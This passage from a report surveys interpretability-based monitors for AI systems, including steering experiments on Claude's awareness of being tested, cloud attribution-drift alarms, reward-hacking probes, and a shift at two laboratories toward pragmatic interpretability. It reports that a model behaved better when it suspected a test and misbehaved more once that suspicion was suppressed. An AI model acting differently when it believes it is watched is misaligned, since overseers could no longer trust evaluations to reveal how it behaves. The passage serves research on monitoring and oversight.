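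This result has been interpreted in two ways. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe a model that recognised the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Henry reports a milder interpretation from Anthropic, that recognising a test may mostly have reminded the model of its principles. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more than its predecessor, which had done so in about 11% of cases. The experiment shows that the suspicion affected the model's behaviour, but not why.

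The finding matters for monitors whichever reading is right. A designer who used those 100 scenarios to collect examples of misbehaviour would have found none, and might have concluded that there was nothing to monitor. She could have noticed the problem without looking inside the model, because Claude usually mentioned its suspicion, but she would have needed access to the activations to produce misbehaviour that she could test a monitor on.

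For Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used text readouts to generate possible explanations, then checked them with other methods, including attribution graphs (a form of circuit analysis). Lindsey says his team now invests heavily in such investigations, including some into the causes of recent cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, so more examples may follow.

### Attribution drift in the cloud

Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI have both offered customers an alarm that goes off when an input's average attribution changes. These are the clearest examples of commercial products that use an explanation method to trigger an alarm, and they predate the probes on Gemini and Claude.

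Their availability shows that a bank or hospital can switch the alarm on, but not how many have or whether the alarm has prevented any harm. To establish that it has, a customer would have to report how many alarms it received, how many preceded a real fall in accuracy, and in how many cases a direct check on the inputs would have caught the problem as early. The example of the faulty laboratory connection showed why the last figure is especially important.

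A team might also use the alarm for ordinary maintenance, such as deciding when to retrain a model that recommends films. The explanation method would then be in real use, but this would be weak evidence that it is reliable enough for a medical device.

### Heatmaps, circuits and extracted rules

None of the studies that developed heatmap, circuit or rule-based methods reports a deployed monitor that uses one as its signal. ThirdEye ran only in a driving simulator. Attribution graphs have helped explain particular answers after the model gave them, but a person has to interpret each graph, so they are ill-suited to checking millions of requests.

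HUDD came closer to industry, but Fahmy and colleagues used its clusters, and the rules SEDE derived from them, to retrain networks rather than monitor them. Cheng and colleagues describe a decision tree that does work as a monitor, but it comes from simulator runs.

More recent methods have not yet been deployed either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons in open language models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could be useful for a first version of a monitor, before anyone has collected labelled examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking that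 it says could be used for real-time detection at scale.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Nanda and colleagues now think they made serious tactical errors. They had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, but could not say how a smaller error affected the SAE's practical usefulness. They learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes described earlier.

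In December 2025, the team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A near-complete account of a network still seemed far out of reach, but partial understanding had already produced useful results, most notably in steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team now ties each project to a task that gives measurable feedback. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and using complicated ones only after those fail, an approach Nanda and colleagues call "method minimalism".

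Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey, its main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and it now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of the team's priorities is monitoring misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

A commenter on the post objected to the change at Google DeepMind, arguing that planning research around its likely impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity and cannot be predicted. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that more ambitious work could eventually succeed, and they want some of it to continue.

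The evidence supports the pragmatic advice for designers who have labelled examples, since simple probes have repeatedly matched or beaten more elaborate signals. The objection is stronger for hidden intent, where nobody can label the examples. The kind of monitor Christiano proposed needs a much fuller explanation of normal behaviour than current methods provide, and a field that works only on problems with quick feedback might never produce one.

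### What companies leave out

A company has more reason to announce a monitor that works than one it abandoned. If ten companies tried SAE probes, nine found that ordinary probes did just as well, and only the tenth published its result, readers would know of one trial and one success. The Rakuten account is more informative than most because it includes the small model that matched or beat the probe. Even so, the vendor, Goodfire, puts the lower end of the cost saving at 15 times on a separate marketing page and at 10 times in the technical account.

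Published figures also tend to cover what is easy to measure. Anthropic can count refusals on real traffic, but no company can count the attacks its monitors missed. Companies may also withhold thresholds and examples because these would help attackers. Paul Christiano made a related complaint about forecasts of AI risk in a November 2026 lecture quoted by Henry, saying that the necessary evidence is developers' "closely held proprietary information".

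In the car industry, companies keep secrets even from their own customers. The engineer who told Heyn and colleagues that a supplier would not explain its system could not have known whether it contained a monitor based on heatmaps or extracted rules. Language-model developers publish much more of their research, which may be one reason their monitors take up most of the table. The lack of a published example is therefore weaker evidence that a method is not used in cars and factories than that it is not used at the large AI laboratories.
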